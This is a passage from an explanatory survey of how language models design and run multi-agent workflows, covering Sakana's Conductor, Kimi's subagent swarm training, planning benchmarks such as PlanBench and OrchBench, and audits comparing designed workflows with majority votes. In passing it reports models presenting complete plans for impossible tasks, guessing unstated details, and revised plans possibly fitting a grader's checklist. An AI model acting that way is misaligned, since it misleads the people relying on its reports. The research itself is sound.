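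One programming problem was to count the stretches of a list that contain every distinct value in the list. The Conductor assigned one model to find an efficient method and another to write it in Python. The second model's entry in the Conductor's last list gave it access to the first model's answer. So the Conductor has to choose what to pass on as well as how to divide the work.

During training, software runs the workflow and gives the Conductor a reward:

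| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Software can't read the lists | 0 |
| The workflow runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.5 |
| The workflow gives the right answer | 1 |

The Conductor writes several workflows for the same problem, and the training method compares them by calculating

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four workflows earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then favours the successful workflow over the unreadable one. Once the Conductor always writes readable lists, the rewards differ only by whether the answer is right.

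Reasoning models are trained with almost the same procedure, which rewards a readable format and a correct answer. The difference is that the Conductor is rewarded for what other models produce when they follow its workflow, rather than for its own solution.

Training took only 200 rounds on 960 problems, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to the strength of the worker models. Early on, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but didn't assign a worker to check the results. By the end it used planners, checkers and rounds of revision, and it scored slightly higher than its best worker. Nobody had specified these arrangements, though the training prompt contained detailed instructions and example workflows written by people.

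The team later trained a version that can choose itself as a worker. When it does, it receives its earlier workflow and the result, and either returns the answer or writes a new workflow. The team trained another version with a random selection of workers for each question, so that it could adapt to whichever models a user has.

### Kimi's agent swarm

The Conductor's workflows have at most five steps. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to manage workflows with far more steps. According to Kimi's announcement, these can involve up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, with no predefined roles or workflow. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines such swarms of subagents more generally, as systems in which an orchestrator sets each subagent's role, model, tools and context while the task is running.

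According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and their replies are treated as outside information, like the text of a web page. Moonshot made this choice because the final answer doesn't reliably show how well each subagent did. If every agent learned from the same result, training could reward a subagent's mistake when the answer was right, or punish its good work when the answer was wrong.

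Two problems could arise if only the final answer counted, or if the reward simply favoured more subagents. In what Moonshot calls serial collapse, the orchestrator does everything itself and never learns to delegate. In spurious parallelism, it starts many subagents without dividing the task in a useful way. The reward has three parts to deal with this:

reward = λ₁ × (starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + task success

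The first bonus encourages delegation, and the second discourages unproductive subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so that by the end of training the reward depends only on success at the task.

Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which roughly measure how long a run takes. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three searches for the Lisbon trip, and the searches take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage has 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 steps in total. Splitting the longest search into two searches of 15 steps would reduce the critical steps to 16. Adding a pointless search of five steps would leave the number unchanged, so the limit encourages faster runs but does little to prevent wasted tokens.

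Moonshot built training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many sources or downloading large numbers of files. Dividing the work helps on these tasks, but Moonshot never told the model to work in parallel in the training prompts and left that decision to the model. A model trained this way might start too many subagents on a task like the Minecraft wall, where one agent does better alone.

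*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey published in May 2026, found no other industrial system whose makers had publicly described training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. It lists up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the later Kimi K2.6, but without enough detail to reproduce the training. OpenAI's coding tool Codex also runs agents in parallel, but the survey lists no public training objective of this kind for it. The public evidence may therefore reveal little about how other leading companies train their models to delegate.

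Lu and colleagues describe two further academic systems. FlowSteer, from 2026, trains a model to build a workflow through small edits, and EvoMAS mutates and recombines workflow designs as new requests arrive. Building by small edits may let training credit individual choices, whereas Kimi's final reward covers the whole run.

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | The model may change | People fix | Signal of a good design |
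|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Discover | Choice and wording of advice, layout of the form | List of advice, one sample form | None from outside |
| Meta-prompting | Experts and their instructions | General instruction, message format | Model's own judgement |
| Meta Agent Search | Almost the whole program | Helper code, models, questions | Validation score |
| AFlow | Prompts and connections | Worker model, menu of operations | Average of five validation runs |
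| MASS | Prompts (software picks the layout) | Order of blocks, maximum number of agents | Validation score |
| MAS-Zero | Subtasks and blocks for each problem | The four kinds of block | Model's review of intermediate results |
| MoFlow | One part of the workflow at a time | Five goals, pool of operations | Measured or predicted results on each goal |
| Conductor | Subtasks, workers, what each worker sees | Available workers, five-step limit | Right answers during training |
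| Kimi K2.5 | When to delegate, and what | Subagent model, training tasks | Task success, plus early bonuses |

None of these signals requires a person to understand the design. The Conductor writes its instructions in ordinary language partly because its workers learned from human text and must be able to follow them. This supports Drexler's expectation that people may also be able to read a plan written for other agents, although here too the readability is a by-product.

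### Where the parallel with chain of thought breaks

"Let's think step by step" probably worked because models had already read huge numbers of worked solutions in textbooks and online forums. They have also read project plans and office procedures, but these describe work divided among people, who remember earlier meetings and can ask a colleague when something is unclear. Until recently there were hardly any teams of AI agents to write about, so models probably had few examples to learn from. Serial collapse and the weak designs that Ke and colleagues got from off-the-shelf models both fit this explanation, but neither proves it.

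Developers can now collect the missing records. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSCOUT*, start from logs of successful tool use in finance, sport, travel and weather. Their software finds the most common pattern of tool calls, turns it into a first workflow and improves it with a tree search like AFlow's. The score combines another model's rating of the final result with a measure of whether the workflow called the right tools:

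tool score = matching calls in the right order ÷ number of calls in the longer log

If the log for a trip contains a flight search, a hotel search and a currency conversion, a new workflow that makes the same calls but repeats the hotel search scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. This method checks the process as well as the answer. However, it requires logs that someone has already validated, and it would penalize a better workflow that used different tools.

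Workflows also act on the world. A failed chain of thought only wastes some computation, so training can discard thousands of them. A full AFlow search runs up to 20 designs five times each on every validation question. If one of those questions were the Lisbon request and the booking agent had a real credit card, the search could make 100 bookings and spend up to €150,000. Developers can use a simulated booking site instead, but a workflow that does well there may depend on ways the simulation differs from real sites.

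Running generated programs requires some care, even when they only answer questions. Hu and colleagues ran theirs in isolated environments and inspected them by hand, though they thought deliberate harm was highly unlikely. They tested only single-step questions and left tasks with repeated actions for later work.

A bad division is also harder to detect than a wrong answer. A workflow can score well even when part of it is broken, as the jumbled comments in the ARC design show. Scores also depend on luck. Suppose one division succeeds 75% of the time and another 65%. If software tries each once on 20 questions, the worse division has about a 30% chance of scoring at least as well as the better one. With 128 questions, the chance falls to about 5%. Luck is more likely to determine the result when a search picks the highest score among 25 designs.

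Adding agents also makes it harder to judge each one from a single final score. Zhou and colleagues, who built MASS, point out that there are usually no correct answers to compare the intermediate outputs with. If the Lisbon trip goes over budget, the flight agent may have missed a cheaper fare, the hotel agent may have ignored its limit, or the orchestrator may have given each of them €1,000 to spend.

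## How good are the plans that models write?

When a workflow fails, its final score doesn't show whether the plan was bad or an agent carried out a good plan badly. Researchers can separate the two by checking a model's plan before an agent acts on it. This is easiest in toy worlds with exact rules, where a program can check every step.

In one of these, Blocksworld, a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to get the orange block onto the red one. The shortest plan has four steps: lift the yellow block, put it down, pick up the orange block and place it on the red one.

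A plan that starts by picking up the orange block includes an impossible step, because the yellow block is on top of it. A plan that never puts the yellow block down is missing a step, since the hand is still full. The right steps in the wrong order fail too. A valid plan can also include unnecessary steps. When GPT-4 solved this problem, it added two by moving the red block to the table before putting the orange block on it. Real tasks often have constraints as well. A Lisbon itinerary in which every booking is possible still fails if it totals €1,700 and the budget is €1,500.

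Writing a plan is a different skill from carrying it out, and both are different from revising it when something unexpected happens.

### The sceptical case

Early claims that language models could plan mostly came from everyday tasks, where a model might be recalling a plan it had read. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of tests to distinguish planning from recall. Each prompt gives the permitted actions, the starting position and the goal, and software checks the model's plan. There are eight kinds of test, including finding the optimal plan, judging a given plan and replanning after an unexpected change. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 problems. It judged given plans correctly 58.6% of the time and replanned successfully 48.1% of the time.

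PlanBench also has disguised versions, which replace the names of actions, objects and their properties with misleading words or random strings. The rules don't change, so a conventional planning program does equally well. GPT-4 scored only 4.3% on disguised Blocksworld, and about 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the words back.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded that models retrieve approximate plans instead of working them out. They argue that a model may know a lot about what goes into a wedding, but a plan that someone can carry out must also handle the ways its parts interfere with one another. A plan that ignores this interference can look reasonable to a lay reader but fail in practice.

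They also argued that models can't fix their plans by checking their own work. In an experiment on colouring graphs, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Self-criticism made its results worse because GPT-4 rejected correct solutions it happened to produce.

They proposed pairing the model with outside verifiers, in an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo:

1. The model proposes a plan.
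2. Critics examine it. Some are programs that check hard requirements, such as whether each step is possible. Others, which may be language models, comment on style.
3. Software collects the objections and sends them back to the model, which tries again.
4. The system releases the plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

People help write down the rules of each domain and clarify each problem, but they don't coach the model from draft to draft, because that would take too much time and a person who knows the answer may steer the model towards it without realising.

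With up to 15 rounds of feedback, this raised success to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, which involves moving packages by truck and plane. Success reached only about 10% in disguised Blocksworld, because the model rarely produced a plan that would pass. The guarantee also covers only what the critics check. If no critic checks for wheelchair access, a hotel with steps at the entrance will pass.

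### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, on which no earlier model had reached 5%. It solved only 23.6% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps.

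Models have improved a lot since then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, but some of the new ones have hundreds and need more than 1,000 steps. The table shows how many problems each model and the best of three conventional planning programs solved.

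| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead over the conventional planners varied by domain. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten, while the best conventional planner solved 31. In a domain about rovers, Gemini solved 16 problems and the best conventional planner solved 34.

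Gemini solved only 14 fewer problems with the random names. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. But in the four domains it never recognised, it still lost only 7 of the 141 problems it had solved with ordinary names. This is hard to explain if the model only retrieves plans from memory.

Other models still depend heavily on familiar words. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the properties in Blocksworld problems, and the tested model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. They also found that a decades-old planning formula ranks problems very accurately by the length of their shortest plan. Renaming doesn't change that length, so the formula can't predict that a model will do worse on the renamed problem. The effect of renaming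 could matter in a company whose internal tools have obscure names.

Part of the improvement comes from longer reasoning. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a fairly small model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised Blocksworld problem.

Some models have nearly solved the parts of PlanBench tested in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% on both ordinary and disguised tasks. GPT-5.4 scored only 33.3% on disguised Blocksworld, but 100% when it translated the problems into a formal language for a conventional planner to solve. The low score is surprising given how well the older GPT-5 did on Corrêa's harder problems, so the test settings or grading may be partly responsible.

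### What survives of the sceptical case

The claim that language models can't plan is out of date, but the argument for outside checks still holds. The sceptics had already revised their position in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), which describes reasoning models as much better but still fallible sources of plans. Even if 97% of a model's plans were valid, a company that used it to plan 1,000 trips would get about 30 bad plans and would need some way to find them. Corrêa and colleagues used a separate program to check which of the models' plans were valid.

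Conventional planners also need far less computing power than language models when someone can state the problem formally. They ran on one processor core and often took seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

However, adding a conventional planner doesn't always help. On difficult problems in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, La Malfa and colleagues found that their system lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 20%. The model has to translate the problem before the planner can solve it, and a mistake in the translation can produce a valid plan for the wrong problem.

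A checker also needs the right standard. On a test of planning trips through several cities, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 5.3%. La Malfa and colleagues found that the test's answer key counts a travel day as a day in both the departure and arrival cities. GPT-5 counts it only for the departure city. If GPT-5.4 does the same, much of the gap may come from how the models count days rather than how well they plan.

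### When the plan is supplied

A model that fails at a long task may have planned badly, or it may have made a mistake while following a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the second kind of failure by giving models the plan.

Each model received a list of common five-letter words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total after both is 7. The model didn't have to plan anything or know any outside facts.

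Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Some decline was inevitable because errors compound, but the accuracy of each new step also fell. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong totals in the record of the model's earlier answers. The model made more new mistakes when the record contained more wrong totals, even though they scored each step only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly. Larger models had this problem too.

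In this test, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about equally accurate whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Removing the earlier answers from the context also helped models that didn't reason, which is another argument for giving some subtasks a fresh context window.

The researchers also tested how many additions a model could do in one response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six without writing out its steps.

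Sinha and colleagues argue that critics have often mistaken failures of execution for failures of planning. They point to earlier tests in which models began by following the correct solution to a long puzzle and went wrong many moves later. Such a model evidently has the right method. So if an agent fails at a long task, replacing its planner may not help. The agent may instead need reasoning at each step, a record free of earlier mistakes, or a program that does the arithmetic.

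This doesn't show that planning is easy in general. Sinha's task has one correct plan and a few simple operations, whereas a real agent may have to choose among many actions and may be able to undo its mistakes. Planning and execution are also harder to separate in practice than by definition. To write a valid Blocksworld plan, a model must track where every block is after each step, which is much like keeping a running total. Some of the failures on PlanBench may therefore be execution errors made while planning.

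### Whole plans and next steps

Agents usually have more varied tools than a hand that moves blocks. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 cases from 22 domains, and another model graded the answers. In some cases, a model had to write the whole plan in advance. In others, it saw what had happened so far and chose only the next one to three actions. The table shows the share of correct answers.

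| Model | Whole plan | Next actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |

The two columns use different cases, but the researchers also found a gap when they compared the two settings on the same 300 tasks. In whole plans, the most common fault was an unmet constraint, which affected 16.4% of GPT-5's plans and 24.4% of Claude's. Misunderstanding the goal was rare, at about 1% or less for both.

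Adding irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones lowered GPT-5's score on whole plans from 77.3% to 55.4%, but its score on next actions only from 85.3% to 78.7%. A model that writes the whole plan at once has more chances to pick a wrong tool and can't use results to correct its mistakes. This supports giving a planner a short list of tools, or having it plan a few steps at a time.

Some plans were valid but wasteful. In one set of cases, several tools could do the same job at different costs. On the problems that all five tested models solved, Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans cost about 25% more than Gemini 3 Pro's.

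Revision helped a great deal when models wrote whole plans. InternVL3.5-241B, an open model, scored 22.0% without revision, 28.7% when it reviewed its own plans, 51.3% when it reviewed them using a list of common errors, and 60.0% when a separate critic used the list. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) also reports strong results from self-criticism, including in disguised Blocksworld. So the sceptics' early finding that models can't improve their own plans no longer holds in general. But when InternVL used the same list to review its choice of next actions, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.0% because it sometimes replaced a good choice with a worse one.

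Better plans led to better results, but the results improved less than the plans did. On simulated customer-service tasks, a critic's comments raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that were correct from 43.0% to 83.5%. When the model carried out the revised plans, its average reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Poor execution may have limited the gain, as in Sinha's experiment. The critic also used the same error categories as the grader, so the plans may have improved partly by fitting the grader's checklist.

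### Plans that branch

The plans in PlanBench are lists of actions, but a workflow also has to show which subtasks can run at the same time. For the Lisbon trip, the flight and hotel searches can run in parallel, but the budget check has to wait for both. Running "flights, hotels, budget, booking" one step at a time would work, but the hotel search would wait unnecessarily for the flight search. If the budget check instead starts after the hotel search alone, it may miss the price of the flights.

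*Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (2024) introduced WorFBench, a benchmark in which models divide tasks into subtasks and state how these depend on one another. One score compares the order of the subtasks with a reference plan, and another compares the whole graph of dependencies. Models scored much lower on the graphs. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025), which uses the benchmark's 2,146 test tasks, reports a gap of up to 15% between the two scores, even for advanced models of the time.

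This is closer to workflow design than stacking blocks is. However, a model may lose points for dividing a task differently from the reference plan, even if its division works equally well.

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests the stage of planning after the one WorFBench covers. It gives the model a graph of 10 to 1,000 subtasks and their dependencies. The model assigns the subtasks to agents, then decides which results to pass between agents and how much to shorten them. A simulator calculates the quality, time and token use without running any agents.

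If a plan forgets to pass on a result that another agent needs, the simulator halves the quality of that input. It then combines the inputs to a subtask by taking their geometric mean. Suppose the budget check needs the flight and hotel results, both of perfect quality, but the plan forgets to pass on the hotel result. The quality of the check is then

√(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71

Across nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, keeping the information that later subtasks needed mattered more than adding agents. Running more subtasks in parallel also helped less as more handoffs were missed.

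The overall score gives equal weight to quality, speed and token use, which seems too forgiving. If nothing else went wrong, the plan that lost the hotel result could still score (0.71 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.90, even though a budget check without the hotel price is nearly worthless.

To validate the simulator, Ren and colleagues compared its scores for six models with the quality of their real work in Claude Code. The correlation was 0.82 but fell to 0.42 when they left out one model, so the simulator is less reliable for ranking models than for finding missing handoffs, where it is useful. It also doesn't test whether a model can find the right subtasks, which was GPT-3's main difficulty on the maths problems it failed.

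### Variation between runs

The quality of a model's plans for the same task may vary from one attempt to the next. The best evidence comes from La Malfa and colleagues, who ran each test three times with 50 problems per run. GPT-5.4 averaged 33.3% on disguised Blocksworld, with a spread of 2.4 points. If the model had a one-in-three chance of solving each problem, luck alone would typically move a run's score by nearly 7 points. The model may therefore have solved mostly the same problems each time, but three runs are too few to be sure.

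The grader was inconsistent too. When GPT-5-mini graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the highest and lowest scores on a test differed by 6.8 points on average, and by 12 points on one test. Much of the apparent variation between runs could therefore come from the grader. A program that checks each step against fixed rules gives the same answers the same score every time.

Plans can also vary even when their success rate is steady. One plan for Lisbon might check the hotel entrance before comparing prices, and another might check it just before booking. Both could work, but a traveller who has approved the first hasn't approved the second. For repeated tasks, developers can avoid this variation by saving an approved plan and reusing it.

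### Noticing that a plan has failed

Some planning problems have no solution, and the correct response is to report that. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible, wrote a complete plan that could not work for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. On versions of the problems with random names, it identified 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

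Sun and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer models and more realistic tasks. They made tasks impossible in four ways and counted how often each model declined to write a plan.

| Why the task is impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory constraints | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Missing information | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| Missing tool | 75% | 65% | 16% |
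| Missing image or video | 89% | 16% | 53% |

Ordinary requests often leave out information the model needs. The Lisbon request, for example, doesn't say when the group wants to travel or where it will leave from. A model that guesses can produce a detailed itinerary that looks complete, so a traveller should tell it to ask about anything it needs to know.

Models were better at responding to problems partway through. When a tool returned a faulty result and a substitute was available, GPT-5 switched to the substitute in 76.3% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 44.3%, and in 24.3% it tried the broken tool again.

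## Do workflows designed by models beat simpler ones?

A model's plan can be sound and still not be worth its cost. If a workflow makes 40 calls to a model, the same money might buy 40 direct answers, and the most common of them might be just as good. Many published comparisons compare the workflow only with a single answer, which mixes the gain from the design with the gain from extra computation.

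### What a fair comparison needs

The model-designed workflow and the simpler method should use the same model, because even a poorly designed workflow on GPT-5 can beat a single call to GPT-4o. They should also cost about the same to run. The simpler method should be a strong one, such as a reasoning model or a majority vote over several samples.

Designs should be tested on questions that played no part in the search, because they can score higher on the questions that guided it. In one version of the search in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, by El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, the best designs averaged 76.3% on the MMLU exam questions that guided the search and 67.8% on new ones.

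*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison between workflows could match: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Because two methods will rarely match on all six, *PACE* proposes separate requirements for showing that a workflow helps and showing that it doesn't. Showing that it helps requires beating a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. Showing that it doesn't help requires a baseline that used no more of that resource and did at least as well.

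### Eight samples and a vote

Suppose a model designs a workflow in which three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. With a 1,000-token prompt and 500-token answers, an ordinary call uses 1,500 tokens, so the six calls use 9,000. In the second round, each copy also reads two other answers, which adds 3 × 2 × 500 = 3,000 tokens. The total is 12,000, as much as eight ordinary calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the general formula for K agents and T rounds:

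equivalent samples = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. In this case it is a third, so the formula gives 6 + 2 = 8. The workflow would cost only about as much as seven calls at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, because tokens the model reads are cheaper than tokens it writes.

Say the questions have yes-or-no answers, a single call is right 60% of the time and the workflow is right 70% of the time. That looks like a gain of 10 points. But if eight samples are independent and a coin toss breaks ties, a majority vote is right with probability

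P(at least 5 right) + ½ × P(exactly 4 right) ≈ 0.594 + 0.116 = 0.71

So the vote does as well as the workflow for the same number of tokens, and the copies gained nothing by reading one another's answers.

Real samples aren't independent. If the model gets the same 60% of questions right every time, a vote also scores 60% and the workflow's gain is genuine. Researchers can only tell whether this is the case by running the vote. In one set of results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analysed, single answers averaged 67.0% accuracy, five agents that debated for two rounds scored 71.5%, and a vote of five samples scored 74.7%. The debate was therefore 4.5 points better than a single answer but about 3 points worse than the vote. Across the audited studies, teams of agents beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a sampled baseline. In 53 of these, they had no advantage over that baseline.

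Voting doesn't always beat debate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate beat a vote by 1.3 points with similar compute on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, while in the *PACE* experiment debate scored 1.5 points lower than a vote on the same exam. Voting also requires answers that can match. Eight itineraries for Lisbon will all be different, so a better baseline for that task would be to generate eight drafts and use one more call to pick or combine the best.

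### What the designers report

The papers that introduced these methods mostly report large gains. The table compares them with the vote that each paper used as a baseline.

| Method and model | Test | Designed workflow | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, GPT-3.5 | Reading | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| | Maths in several languages | 53.4 | 28.2 |
| | MMLU | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| | PhD-level science | 34.6 | 30.5 |
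| AFlow, GPT-4o mini | Average of six tests | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| MAS-Zero, GPT-4o | Competition maths | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| | PhD-level science | 50.6 | 43.4 |

Some of these gains are smaller or less certain than they look. In Hu and colleagues' maths test, a human-designed debate scored 39.0, so Meta Agent Search beat the best human design by 14 points rather than 25. The science results have margins of error of about 3 points either way. MAS-Zero's competition maths test had only 24 problems, of which MAS-Zero solved eight and the vote solved four. The vote used nine samples to match MAS-Zero's nine candidate answers, but five of those candidates came from workflows that each made several calls.

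AFlow's baseline has a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues, who built AFlow, ran GPT-4o mini at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. If they also used this setting for the vote, its five samples would have been nearly identical. That would help explain why the vote added only 1.3 points to a single chain of thought, compared with nearly 8 points in the results from *PACE*.

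Rival methods also tend to do badly in each new paper. In AFlow's tests, Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2, below the 72.8 that GPT-4o mini scored when asked the questions directly. Ke and colleagues, who built MAS-Zero, later found that earlier automatic methods often did worse than a plain chain of thought on harder problems. With GPT-4o, Meta Agent Search solved none of the competition maths problems or software tasks. MaAS, which picks a workflow for each question from a trained network of options, averaged 23.0%, compared with 23.3% for a chain of thought, 28.4% for AFlow and 35.8% for MAS-Zero. Competitors ran these tests, and they had little reason to tune rival methods carefully.

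Zhou and colleagues also report that their method, MASS, beat earlier systems by a wide margin with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But their preliminary tests suggest that much of the benefit of workflow search may come from better prompts. On maths problems, automatically improving one agent's prompt raised accuracy more per token than adding samples, self-review or debate. Voting among answers produced with the improved prompt raised accuracy further. A search that improves both prompts and layout therefore has an unfair advantage over a baseline with a standard prompt.

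Lu and colleagues compared the newer MoFlow only with six other workflow generators, so their results don't show whether it beats a simpler method such as taking a vote among several answers.

### A retest with stronger models

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough independent comparison, although some of the researchers had also built MAS-Zero, one of the methods tested. Their own method did badly, which makes the results more credible. The researchers tested six automatic methods with four models. The table shows results for GPT-5 with four of the methods, and total costs, including searches, over the four tests.

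| Method | Science | Hard maths | Software | Research | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 87.1% | 29.9% | 43.9% | 83.3% | $68 |
| Vote of five | 87.4% | 33.9% | 57.1% | 83.9% | $516 |
| AFlow | 84.1% | 32.7% | 39.1% | 75.8% | $2,247 |
| Meta Agent Search | 85.2% | 34.6% | 27.2% | 67.6% | $2,454 |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8% | 38.2% | 45.5% | 71.6% | $4,294 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5% | 37.6% | 41.8% | 77.9% | $360 |

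The vote beat all four methods on everything except hard maths. On hard maths, MAS-Orchestra, which uses a model trained to delegate, much like Sakana's Conductor, gave the best result for the money. It beat the vote by 3.7 points but cost $147, compared with $116 for the vote. Under the rule in *PACE*, this isn't yet proof of a gain, because the baseline was cheaper. A vote of six or seven samples would be a fairer comparison.

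MAS-Zero's results differed greatly between the two papers. With GPT-4o on the science questions, it originally beat a chain of thought, 50.6% to 45.8%, but in the retest it lost, 43.4% to 53.4%. Part of the problem seems to be how it picks its final answer. GPT-4o chose the plain chain of thought, the earliest candidate on its list, more than 45% of the time. Candidates from the later rounds of design supplied less than 15% of the final answers, so most of the money went on designs that had no effect on the result.

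The designs were often simpler than they looked. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined 14 final workflows from AFlow and found that seven just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, which is very similar to taking a vote. The search had cost hundreds of dollars. In DyLAN, another of the six methods, agents with expert roles agreed immediately on over 90% of questions when they ran on GPT-5, so they had nothing to discuss on those questions.

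The retest favours the baselines, because the team reported each baseline's best score from any of the systems' own versions of it. The searches had only 32 validation questions, so luck strongly influenced which design won. To save money, the team also cut Meta Agent Search from 30 rounds to between 5 and 15 on three of the four GPT-5 tests, which may explain some of its low scores. The paper's claim that the vote consistently wins is also too strong. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, none of the six methods scored below the vote on the science questions, and DyLAN beat it by about 4 points at half the cost.

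### Whether the search pays for itself

Meta Agent Search is supposed to improve by learning from its archive of earlier designs. El and colleagues tested this by varying how much of the archive the designer model saw. The model's best design averaged 55.9% on new questions when it saw only the seven starting designs and none of its own, compared with 55.2% when it saw the seven best designs so far and 52.2% when it saw every earlier design. All three beat the best starting design, which averaged 49.0%, but on PhD-level science questions the gain was at most 1.3 points.

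A search also has to earn back its cost. El and colleagues calculate the cost of each correct answer, including a share of the design cost. Suppose a search costs $44, as one AFlow search did, and raises accuracy from 60% to 70% without making each answer more expensive than 1 cent. The simple method costs 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 cents per correct answer. The workflow reaches the same figure after n questions, where

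4,400 + n = 0.7n × 1.67

which gives n ≈ 26,000. In the actual experiments, designed workflows cost more to run than the starting designs. The best ones broke even after about 15,000 questions on two of the four tests and never did on the others.

This measure suits tasks where a wrong answer is harmless and easy to spot, but not the Lisbon trip, where one inaccessible hotel could cost more than thousands of model calls. A company that answers the same kind of question every day could also justify a search that makes no sense for a single traveller.

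### One agent playing every role

If a designed workflow helps, the benefit may come from the steps themselves or from dividing them among separate agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests this by having one agent carry out the whole workflow in a single conversation. Software adds each role's instructions when that role's turn comes, and the agent keeps everything it has already read and written.

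On six tests with GPT-4o mini, AFlow's workflows averaged 78.9 when separate agents ran them and 77.7 when a single agent did. The single agent was about 35% cheaper by the researchers' estimate, because the model can reuse its processing of earlier text instead of repeating it for every role. It did clearly worse on HotpotQA, the multi-step Wikipedia questions, scoring 68.4 compared with 72.1 for separate agents. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips with tools, it matched the separate agents at a lower cost.

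The same paper contains some of the best evidence for model-designed workflows. Its own search method, OneFlow, uses one model to propose designs and another to cut their cost. When a single agent ran these workflows, they averaged 79.4, compared with 75.3 for a chain of thought and 73.1 for a vote of five. They also cost about a third as much to run as the vote. However, the vote again used a temperature of zero, and on one maths test it scored 13 points below a single chain of thought, so something was probably wrong with it. The 4-point gain over a chain of thought is more believable, although it came from a small model that doesn't reason by default.

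This supports Drexler's argument insofar as it suggests that models can supply useful structure, but the structure worked about as well without separate roles. A developer would need another reason to separate the roles, such as keeping credit card details away from the agent that reads web pages.

### New tasks and stronger models

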